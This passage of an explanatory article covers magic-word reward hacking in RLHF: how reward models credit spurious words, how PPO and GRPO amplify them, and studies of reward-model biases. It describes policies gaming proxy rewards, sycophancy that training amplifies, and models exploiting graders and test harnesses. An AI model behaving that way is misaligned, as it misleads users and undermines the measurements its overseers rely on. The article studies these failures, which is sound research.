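# Magic-word reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback

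## What is a magic word, and where do reward models and PPO come in?

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a training signal that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures.

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of internet text. Its developers then adjust it using judgements about which answers people like, and the best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot judge every answer written during training, so RLHF uses a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on human or AI judgements to give each answer a single score. A *magic word* is a word, phrase or small stylistic device that raises this score by more than it improves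 the answer. Training a language model to get higher scores can teach it to use magic words whether or not they fit, which is called magic-word reward hacking.

A word is magic when it raises an answer's score without a matching improvement in quality. Frequent use alone doesn't make a word magic. "Therefore" is common in proofs because proofs need it, and when OpenAI looked for other creature words that had become tics, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Readers tend to like concrete examples, so a reward model may reasonably give credit to an answer where "for example" introduces one. If the reward model gives the same credit when no example follows, the phrase is a magic word in that answer. Whether a word is magic therefore depends on its context and on the particular reward model.

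Counting how often a word appears cannot show whether it is a magic word. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert lists the opening "Certainly!" among the recurring signs of over-optimised early chat models. It may be a magic word, but it may also have come from example answers that the models imitated, in which case no scorer need have overrated it.

### The classic pipeline

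*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 could continue a text but did not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a model like this might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, an example from Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*.

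The pipeline starts with imitation, or *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, using the same next-word objective as in pretraining.

Developers next collect *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked with the one a rater preferred. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of one rater's choices would be wrong about another's in roughly a quarter of cases. In newer work, developers often use a language model as the rater, giving it the prompt and both answers and asking which is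 better.

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a language model that had already gone through SFT. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while the largest model it scored had 175 billion.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons, links these numbers to the raters' choices. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend on the difference between their scores:

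$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, A) - r_\theta(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, and $A \succ B$ means that a rater prefers A. The reward model, whose weights are $\theta$, gives A the score $r_\theta(x, A)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so adding a phrase worth half a point to one of two equally scored answers would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 62%.

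The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the reward model incurs a loss of

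$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss is small (0.13) when the preferred answer already leads by two points and large (2.13) when it trails by two. The loss depends on which answer won. It contains nothing about why.

Some developers ask raters to grade answers, say from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between them. According to the RLHF Book, developers usually convert the grades back into pairs and discard the size of the gap, though Meta's Llama 2 team used it to set a margin by which the better answer had to lead. A scorer can also learn from answers that people judged one at a time. It then predicts a label, such as correct or incorrect, and needs no second answer to the same prompt. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are labels of this kind, and Lambert recounts that OpenAI used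 them in a reward model for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. A magic word can exist under any of these arrangements, since each produces a score for an answer.

The last step trains the language model, now the *policy*, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. It needs prompts but no further human labels, and InstructGPT used about 31,000 of them. The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

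$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is now the collection of training prompts, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the set of probabilities the policy gives to all possible answers $y$ to the prompt $x$. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts, and the inner one averages over answers the policy writes. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, which for InstructGPT is the model after SFT.

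$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as before contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that movement: with $\beta$ at 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points of its score. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to pursue the score. Ouyang and colleagues added this *KL penalty* to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, and it also puts a price on making any single word more frequent. (They tried a further term as well, which mixed in ordinary pretraining text to stop the model losing ground on public benchmarks.)

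Classic RLHF pursues this objective with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). In each round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO subtracts the KL penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word). A separate network, called the value model or critic, predicts the expected reward, and the *advantage* is the reward obtained minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each change, which is known as clipping, to keep one lucky batch from moving the policy very far. The updated policy then generates the next batch of answers.

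Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. For InstructGPT, though, most of the comparisons came from models that had only been through SFT. The *policy distribution*, meaning the answers the policy currently writes, can therefore drift away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

### Other ways to use the same preferences

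A reward model can be used without PPO. The simplest alternative is *best-of-N*, in which the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. The language model's weights don't change, but the distribution of kept answers still differs from that of the answers it would ordinarily write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence between the two distributions as $\log N - (N - 1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

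*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use a critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average instead of a critic's prediction. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) identifies this as the key difference from PPO. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so the answer that scored 3 becomes more likely and the answer that scored 1 becomes less likely.

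*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score $r_\theta(x, y)$ with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Each pair directly raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, and the policy writes no new answers during training. There is no separate scorer on which to test a suspicious word. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the raters' preferences still reach the policy.

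*WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical training recipe today as a combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with GRPO widely used for the reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls PPO the workhorse behind GPT-4 and Claude, and GRPO the dominant choice for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Both accounts are second-hand. The RLHF Book notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much PPO is used in training a leading chatbot today.

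The published recipe for Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with SFT on about a million examples, continues with DPO on about a million preference pairs, and ends with a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and its final stage added reward models for general preferences. A program that compares a final number with the correct one doesn't reward wording. Magic words therefore matter mainly where training still uses a learned scorer or preference pairs, and both recipes include such a stage. The KL penalty has become less common, according to the RLHF Book, and many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models switch it off entirely.

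### Proxy reward, true reward and the ways they part

The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that people want, which nobody can measure for every answer. Gao and colleagues therefore used one large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. This gold reward is a stand-in for the true reward and has flaws of its own.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or reduce it. The term covers much more than word choice, and Lambert applies it to current models that exploit automatic graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

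*Overoptimisation* is continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop increasing the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it similarly, as a regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, and treats "reward hacking" as another name for it. For magic words, it seems better to keep the two terms separate. Suppose a policy learns to answer more accurately and, at the same time, to open every reply with a pointless compliment. If the compliment raises the proxy reward, it is reward hacking from the start. But overoptimisation has not yet begun, because the answers as a whole are still improving.

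Lambert also distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised policy can still score highly on new prompts, because the problem is what the score measures. Testing on new prompts alone would therefore not reveal a magic word, since the same reward model could score it too highly there too.

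## How does a reward model come to give credit for a word?

Suppose a rater compares 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one careful and one careless answer, and always picks the careful one. The word "notably" appears in 6% of the careful answers and 2% of the careless ones. In this invented example, the word can earn credit because it is more common in the chosen answers, even if nobody likes the word itself.

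Most pairs carry no information about the word, because neither answer contains it (9,212 pairs) or both do (12). Only the careful answer has it in 588 pairs (6% × 98% of the total), and only the careless answer has it in 188 (2% × 94%). In these 776 pairs, the answer with the word wins 75.8% of the time.

Now give the reward model no information about an answer except whether it contains the word. Its score is $w$ if the word is there and 0 if it isn't, and training has to choose $w$. On the 776 informative pairs the Bradley-Terry loss adds up to

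$$-588 \log \sigma(w) - 188 \log \sigma(-w)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(w) = 588/776$, so $w = \ln(588/188) = \ln(3.13)$, or about 1.14. The other 9,224 pairs don't affect $w$, because their score difference is zero whatever its value. A smaller gap in frequency leads to a smaller credit, so at 3% against 2%, $w$ would be 0.42.

The reward model's probability of 75.8% is correct when the word is the only thing known about the two answers. The credit measures how strongly the word indicates a careful answer. It becomes a problem when the score is used to train a policy, because the policy can add the word to a careless answer and gain 1.14 points without making the answer any more careful. A link like this, which holds in the training data even though the feature doesn't cause the quality, is called a *spurious correlation*.

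Real preference data contain similar imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many leading open reward models are trained on. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. A reward model whose only input was that feature would give a list 0.64 points and jargon 0.18. Lists may make some answers better, and these percentages don't separate that effect from a spurious one.

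### What lowers the credit and what keeps it

A real reward model processes the whole answer, so it can detect some of the care directly. Suppose the raters mistakenly choose the careless answer in one pair out of ten. A model that detects only the word then gives it a credit of 0.88. If the model also recognises the careful answer in half of all pairs, and scores care separately from the word, the best-fitting credit for the word falls to 0.64. If it recognises the careful answer in nine pairs out of ten, the credit falls to 0.20. The credit reaches zero when the model recognises care every time, because the word then adds nothing to the prediction.

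This result depends on raters sometimes making mistakes. If they always chose the careful answer, the pairs in which the model recognises care would soon produce almost no loss, and the remaining pairs alone would determine the word's credit. With enough training, the credit would then return to 1.14, even in a model that recognised care nine times out of ten.

Counterexamples also lower the credit. Adding 200 pairs in which the answer with the word loses would reduce it from 1.14 to 0.42, and adding 400, equal to only 4% of the original data, would cancel it. Collecting more data in the ordinary way wouldn't have this effect, because doubling the collection would double both the 588 wins and the 188 losses, leaving the credit unchanged. Developers could deliberately write the extra pairs, or add ties between answers that differ only in the word, but they would have to know which word to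 suspect or use a method that covers many features at once.

Care is also much harder to detect than a word. Recognising it may mean checking a fact, following a proof or noticing that something is missing, whereas the word is part of the network's input. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions that explain their data before more complicated ones. The model could therefore start giving credit for a word early in training, before it has learned to detect care. This is an inference from general results on neural networks, so it seems plausible rather than established.

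### Different scores for the same comparisons

It is often impossible to tell from preference data which of two features deserves the credit. Suppose every winning answer contains a concrete example introduced by "for example", and every losing answer has neither the example nor the phrase. A reward model could give two points to the example and none to the phrase, one point to each, or two points to the phrase alone. All three versions predict every winner with 88% confidence, so they have the same loss. Their scores differ for an answer that contains the phrase with no example after it, which gets 0, 1 or 2 points respectively. The data *underdetermine* the reward, meaning that several reward functions fit them equally well.

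The overlap is rarely so complete in practice, and a few pairs usually separate the phrase from the example. But if only a handful do, they have little effect on the total loss.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study the problem mathematically. They model a text as the product of hidden factors, some spurious and some that reflect what people intend to reward, and ask when the data suffice to recover the second group. Without further assumptions they generally don't. One of their proofs requires a recorded measure of the spurious feature, such as the answer's length. The other has no such measure and relies on differences among raters instead. Every rater must respond to all the factors that matter, and no spurious factor may influence every rater. (It also assumes that each rater's reward is a linear function of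 the hidden factors, which is a strong simplification.)

If a confident tone sways all the raters a little, their comparisons contain nothing to distinguish it from a real merit, and hiring more raters of the same kind won't help.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues (2025) compared how ten open reward models score the same words. They chose models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and each was built on either Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. The researchers used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This produced a complete ranking of about 256,000 answers for each Gemma-based model and 128,000 for each Llama-based one, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

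Two of the models came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same preference data. Their rankings still differed at both ends:

| | Gemma-based model (2 billion parameters) | Llama-based model (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination, opportunity |
| Among the lowest scores | slurs, words for violent crimes, "Hitler", "ransomware", "pathologist" | code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "jihadists", plain words for gay people |

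"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Gemma-based model also scored "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although the question calls for a noun. Models from a second developer, Skywork, show a similar split. The Gemma-based ones put "love" and "joy" near the top, while the Llama-based one ranked "disputed" and "opinion" just below "life" and "love".

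Some of the low scores look like the 6% and 2% example with the sign reversed. Several models scored ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, even as answers to a harmless question. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words occur disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so the words themselves lose points. They didn't check this against the training data, and the explanation fits "pathologist" less obviously.

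The researchers also tested the models on the names of 7,530 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website called EloEverything had ranked through pairwise votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, "Sports bra" in one and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another. The comparison with humans is weaker evidence than the disagreement among the reward models, because the visitors were self-selected, saw pictures and answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?").

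### The part that comes from pretraining

Two reward models from one developer may differ in more than their underlying language model. Christian and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in 2026, training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. They compared the scores these models gave to two groups of words from a psychological word list. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

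The Llama-based reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based one did, and the Gemma-based one ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the start of training on about 77,000 Skywork pairs and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The underlying language models already showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any reward training.

More data helped in some cases. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. In a further test, reward models based on the Qwen family of language models still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The experiment covers two broad groups of words, so it doesn't establish how much data any one phrase would need.

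Credit for a word can also come from the language model that the reward model is trained from. That model already treats some words as likelier than others, and the preference data correct this only as far as they contain relevant comparisons. A developer who finds a suspicious word could therefore search the preference data and find no imbalance. Leaderboards are not much help either, since Christian and colleagues note that reward models with similar RewardBench performance still have these differences because of their base models.

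Pretraining may also favour common words in general, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study, more frequent English words got higher scores in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain the result for "best". After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst".

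### Does the credit depend on the question?

Changing "greatest" to "best" barely altered the rankings. Changing it to "worst" largely reversed the preference for positive words, so the models were clearly scoring each word as an answer to the question. But non-committal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both "best" and "worst", while some code fragments and names of groups scored badly for both. In these cases, part of the score seems to come from the word itself regardless of the question, which is closer to how a magic word would work. The 2026 study extended the test to 54 wordings of the question and found that the differences between Llama and Gemma were consistent across them.

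A high score for "love" is not evidence of a magic word, because "love" is a reasonable answer to the question. A word could also affect the score quite differently when it is a small addition to a 400-word answer than when it is the entire answer. One-word answers, and especially stray pieces of code, are also unlike most of the answers that reward models learn from. But the method does show that models trained for the same purpose can score the same words very differently.

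Christian and colleagues also looked at longer answers, using a search procedure that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. For the "greatest thing" question, it found that "LIFE" preceded by two asterisks (the Markdown code for bold) and followed by a full stop scored 9.4, while the word alone scored below 3.9. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that difference of more than five points corresponds to winning over 99% of comparisons. This is probably the study's clearest example of a small device raising the score far more than it improves the answer. Many of the longer results were barely grammatical, and one of the best ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A policy held close to its reference model would be unlikely to write that, so training would not necessarily produce the high-scoring strings that search finds.

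### How reward models and human raters differ

Researchers can measure how much a feature changes an ordinary answer's score with a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues built approximate minimal pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Four reward models trained on Skywork data scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

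The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of pairs, so choosing at random would have matched people's choices better.

A reward model's strong preference is not enough to demonstrate a flaw. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, the strongest preference reported, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. With sycophancy, the models chose the flattering answer only slightly less often than people did overall, but disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs.

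Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the presence of each feature correlated with the choices made by a reward model and by people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the model and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The difference in sign is more important, because on average the features counted in an answer's favour with the model and slightly against it with people.

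They interpret this as a sign that reward models amplify small imbalances in the training data. Jargon seems to fit, since it won only 54.4% of the relevant training pairs. But their measure counts which answer scored higher and ignores by how much. In a perfect minimal pair nothing else affects the score, so any positive credit for jargon would make the jargon version win every time, whether it was 0.01 or the 0.18 that the training data would justify for jargon alone. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that reward models credit features that people don't value, but much weaker evidence that the credit is larger than the data warrant. Measuring its size would require the score differences. The rewrites also changed whole passages, so the results don't isolate the value of any single word. Experiments with planted patterns and direct tests of phrases such as "not X but Y" come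 closer to doing that.

The study also tested three commercial language models as raters: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. If developers used language models like these to label preference data, the labels would have the same bias. Even a reward model that fitted those labels perfectly would learn to give credit for flattery.

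## How does PPO turn a small credit into a habit?

In the last section's example, the word "notably" earned 1.14 points because it was more common in careful answers than in careless ones. How often a trained policy uses the word depends on the size of that credit and on β, the weight of the KL penalty. PPO's objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate the effect.

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose the policy could give any probability to any answer. Training would then maximise

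$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \Big[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same number $c$ for every answer:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1 \right) = c$$

Solving for $\pi$, with $c$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

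$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$ over all answers. *EXACT* (2026) sets out the same derivation and credits the result to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues.

If two answers differ only in the word, and the one with it scores $w$ points more, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{w/\beta}$, because everything else cancels. The odds that an answer contains the word grow by the same factor, provided that answers with and without it otherwise score the same.

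Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that doesn't need this condition. If a share $p$ of the reference model's answers has some trait, the optimum changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1 - p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers with the trait and $m_0$ the average over the rest. A few answers with very high scores can dominate such an average when β is small. A word could therefore lose points on average and still spread, if it happened to appear in a handful of the best-scoring answers.

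### From 6% and 2% to nearly always

Suppose the policy answers some questions carefully and others carelessly, and training cannot change which. The careful answers contain "notably" 6% of the time at first and the careless ones 2%. The formula then gives these rates after training:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Careful answers with the word | Careless answers with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 6% | 2% |
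| 1 | 3.1 | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 38% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 299 | 95% | 86% |
| 0.1 | about 90,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the careless answers contain the word exactly as often as the careful ones did before training. *RLVF* (2024) derives the general result. If the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under a good policy to its probability under a bad one, training the bad policy with β = 1 reproduces the good policy, and a smaller β exaggerates the difference between the two.

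Developers often set β well below 1. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports PPO runs at 0.05 and 0.0325, and *REBEL* (2024) also used 0.05 for summarisation. At 0.05, a credit of 0.19 points takes a word from 2% of answers to half of them. A word with that credit would win about 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, so few people looking at the comparisons would notice anything odd. The 0.18 points that jargon would earn from the Skywork pairs would take it from 2% of answers to a little over 40%.

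These values of β are comparable only between reward models with similar scales. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Many PPO programs routinely rescale the scores. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "whitening", which shifts and scales rewards or advantages to an average of zero and a variance of one. If the scores in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.5, whitening them doubles every difference, including the credit for the word, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.05.

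Training approaches the rates in the table gradually, so a run that stops early will fall short of them. According to Shapira and colleagues, PPO closely approximates the formula only near convergence and with a flexible enough network.

They did test the predicted direction, using agreement with a user's false belief as the trait. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the corresponding SFT model, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison involved one trained model and didn't separate the two groups of questions.

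### Why the KL penalty is a weak brake

To use a word in every answer with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, a policy keeps the reference model's answers that already contain the word and drops the rest. If 2% contain it, each remaining answer becomes 50 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If 6% contain it, the divergence is 2.8 nats.

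At β = 0.1, the penalty for always writing "notably" is therefore 0.39 points per answer. The gain is 1.12 points, since 98% of the careless answers receive a credit they didn't have. At β = 1 the penalty would be 3.9 points, which would exceed the gain. Rarity offers little protection, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the word is. Always using a word that normally appears in one answer in 10,000 adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 0.92 points, still less than the word's credit of 1.14.

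Divergences in real training can be much larger than this. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. Two of its runs with 1-billion-parameter models ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. Their summaries got high reward-model scores but did poorly when a judge compared summaries. A divergence of 50 nats could account for a dozen habits at 3.9 nats each.

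PPO usually applies the penalty token by token. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the separate penalties add up to the same total as a single penalty on the whole answer. This leaves the optimum unchanged, and 3.9 nats on one word are penalized no more than 3.9 nats spread over a paragraph. *PageLLM* (2025) nevertheless argues that the token-level penalty dampens reward hacking that relies on a single conspicuous token, because each departure is penalized where it occurs. It could slow the habit down early in training, since the word incurs its penalty immediately while the score arrives only at the end of the answer.

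Developers sometimes train in several rounds and make the latest policy the new reference model each time, which lets the policy move further from the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round with β divided by $k$. At β = 0.2, one round would thus raise the share of careless answers from 2% to 86%, and two rounds would raise it past 99.9%. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores did behave as if β were lower, but the true reward was significantly higher with reference resets than with a lower β.

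### One word's path through PPO

The formula describes the destination. PPO gets there by repeating a few steps, none of which looks for words.

The policy first writes a batch of answers. If the batch has 512 answers, as in *REBEL*, and all the questions are careless ones, about ten answers will contain "notably". The reward model then gives each whole answer a single score, which doesn't show which words earned it. Huang and colleagues take this score from the final end-of-text token and ignore the values the network computes at earlier positions. In their models, those earlier values were almost always negative. In one summary, the values ran from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last, and only the 0.65 counted.

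PPO then computes the advantage, which is the reward minus the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 2 points for a prompt and an ordinary answer with "notably" gets 3.14. Its advantage is +1.14, so PPO makes all its tokens somewhat more likely, including "the" and "of". Another answer contains the word but also a bad mistake and scores 1.5, so PPO makes its tokens less likely. Without the word it would have scored 0.36, and PPO would have reduced their probability more.

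Over many answers, a word unrelated to the score appears in both high-scoring and low-scoring ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. "Notably" adds 1.14 points wherever it appears, so its average push is upwards. If scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the random error in that average is about 0.63 points after ten occurrences, and the upward push may be hard to see in a single batch. The error falls to 0.2 points after 100 occurrences and keeps falling as the word becomes more common.

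The size of the push follows from the objective. Treat the word as a single yes-or-no choice with probability $p$, and let $L$ be its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, with $L_0$ the log-odds in the reference model. Leaving clipping aside, the average push on $L$ is proportional to

$$p(1 - p)\,\big[\,w - \beta\,(L - L_0)\,\big]$$

At the start, $L$ equals $L_0$ and only the credit counts. The factor $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.02 when the word appears in 2% of answers to 0.25 when it appears in half, so the same credit then pushes about thirteen times as hard. A magic word may therefore be barely noticeable for a long time and then take over fairly quickly. The push ends when $L - L_0 = w/\beta$, which gives the same factor $e^{w/\beta}$ as the formula.

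In the last step, clipping, PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method, recommends a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio of new to old. Once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more likely than before, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

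Clipping therefore prevents large, destructive steps, but it doesn't change their initial direction, because the clipped and unclipped objectives are identical to first order near the old policy. The permitted range also moves with the policy, since each batch is compared with the policy that generated it and not with the original. A word whose frequency grew by 20% per batch would go from 2% of answers to over half in 18 batches. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would fill about 60 batches of 512. Real growth is likely to be slower at first because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small. Clipping alone would still leave enough room for a habit to form, because only the KL penalty measures the distance from the original policy.

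### A word has to be sampled first

PPO can only reward answers that the policy writes. A word the reference model uses once in a million answers has about a 3% chance of appearing in 31,000 answers. If it doesn't appear, PPO never assigns it an advantage, however highly the reward model would have scored it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that, as β approaches zero, the policy in the exact solution concentrates on the best-scoring answers the reference model can produce.

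For words that are rare but possible, the exact solution and actual training can give very different results. Take a word found in one answer in 10,000, again with a credit of 1.14. At β = 0.1 the formula puts it in 90% of answers. But in a PPO run of 31,000 answers, the word would appear about three times at its starting rate, and those few pushes could easily be lost among the random ones. Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor $p(1-p)$ that a trait the reference model almost never shows will hardly grow. That is right for moderate optimisation, but with a small enough β the exponential outweighs the factor. A real policy is then protected mainly by the limited number of training samples.

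Supervised fine-tuning therefore influences which magic words emerge. If a phrase already appears in 2% of the example answers, PPO can reinforce it from the first batch. Two developers who use the same reward model but different example answers could plausibly end up with models that have different verbal habits, and neither habit has to be the one the reward model overrates most.

### How GRPO can magnify a tiny credit

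Standard GRPO doesn't stop at subtracting the group's average score from each answer's. It also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

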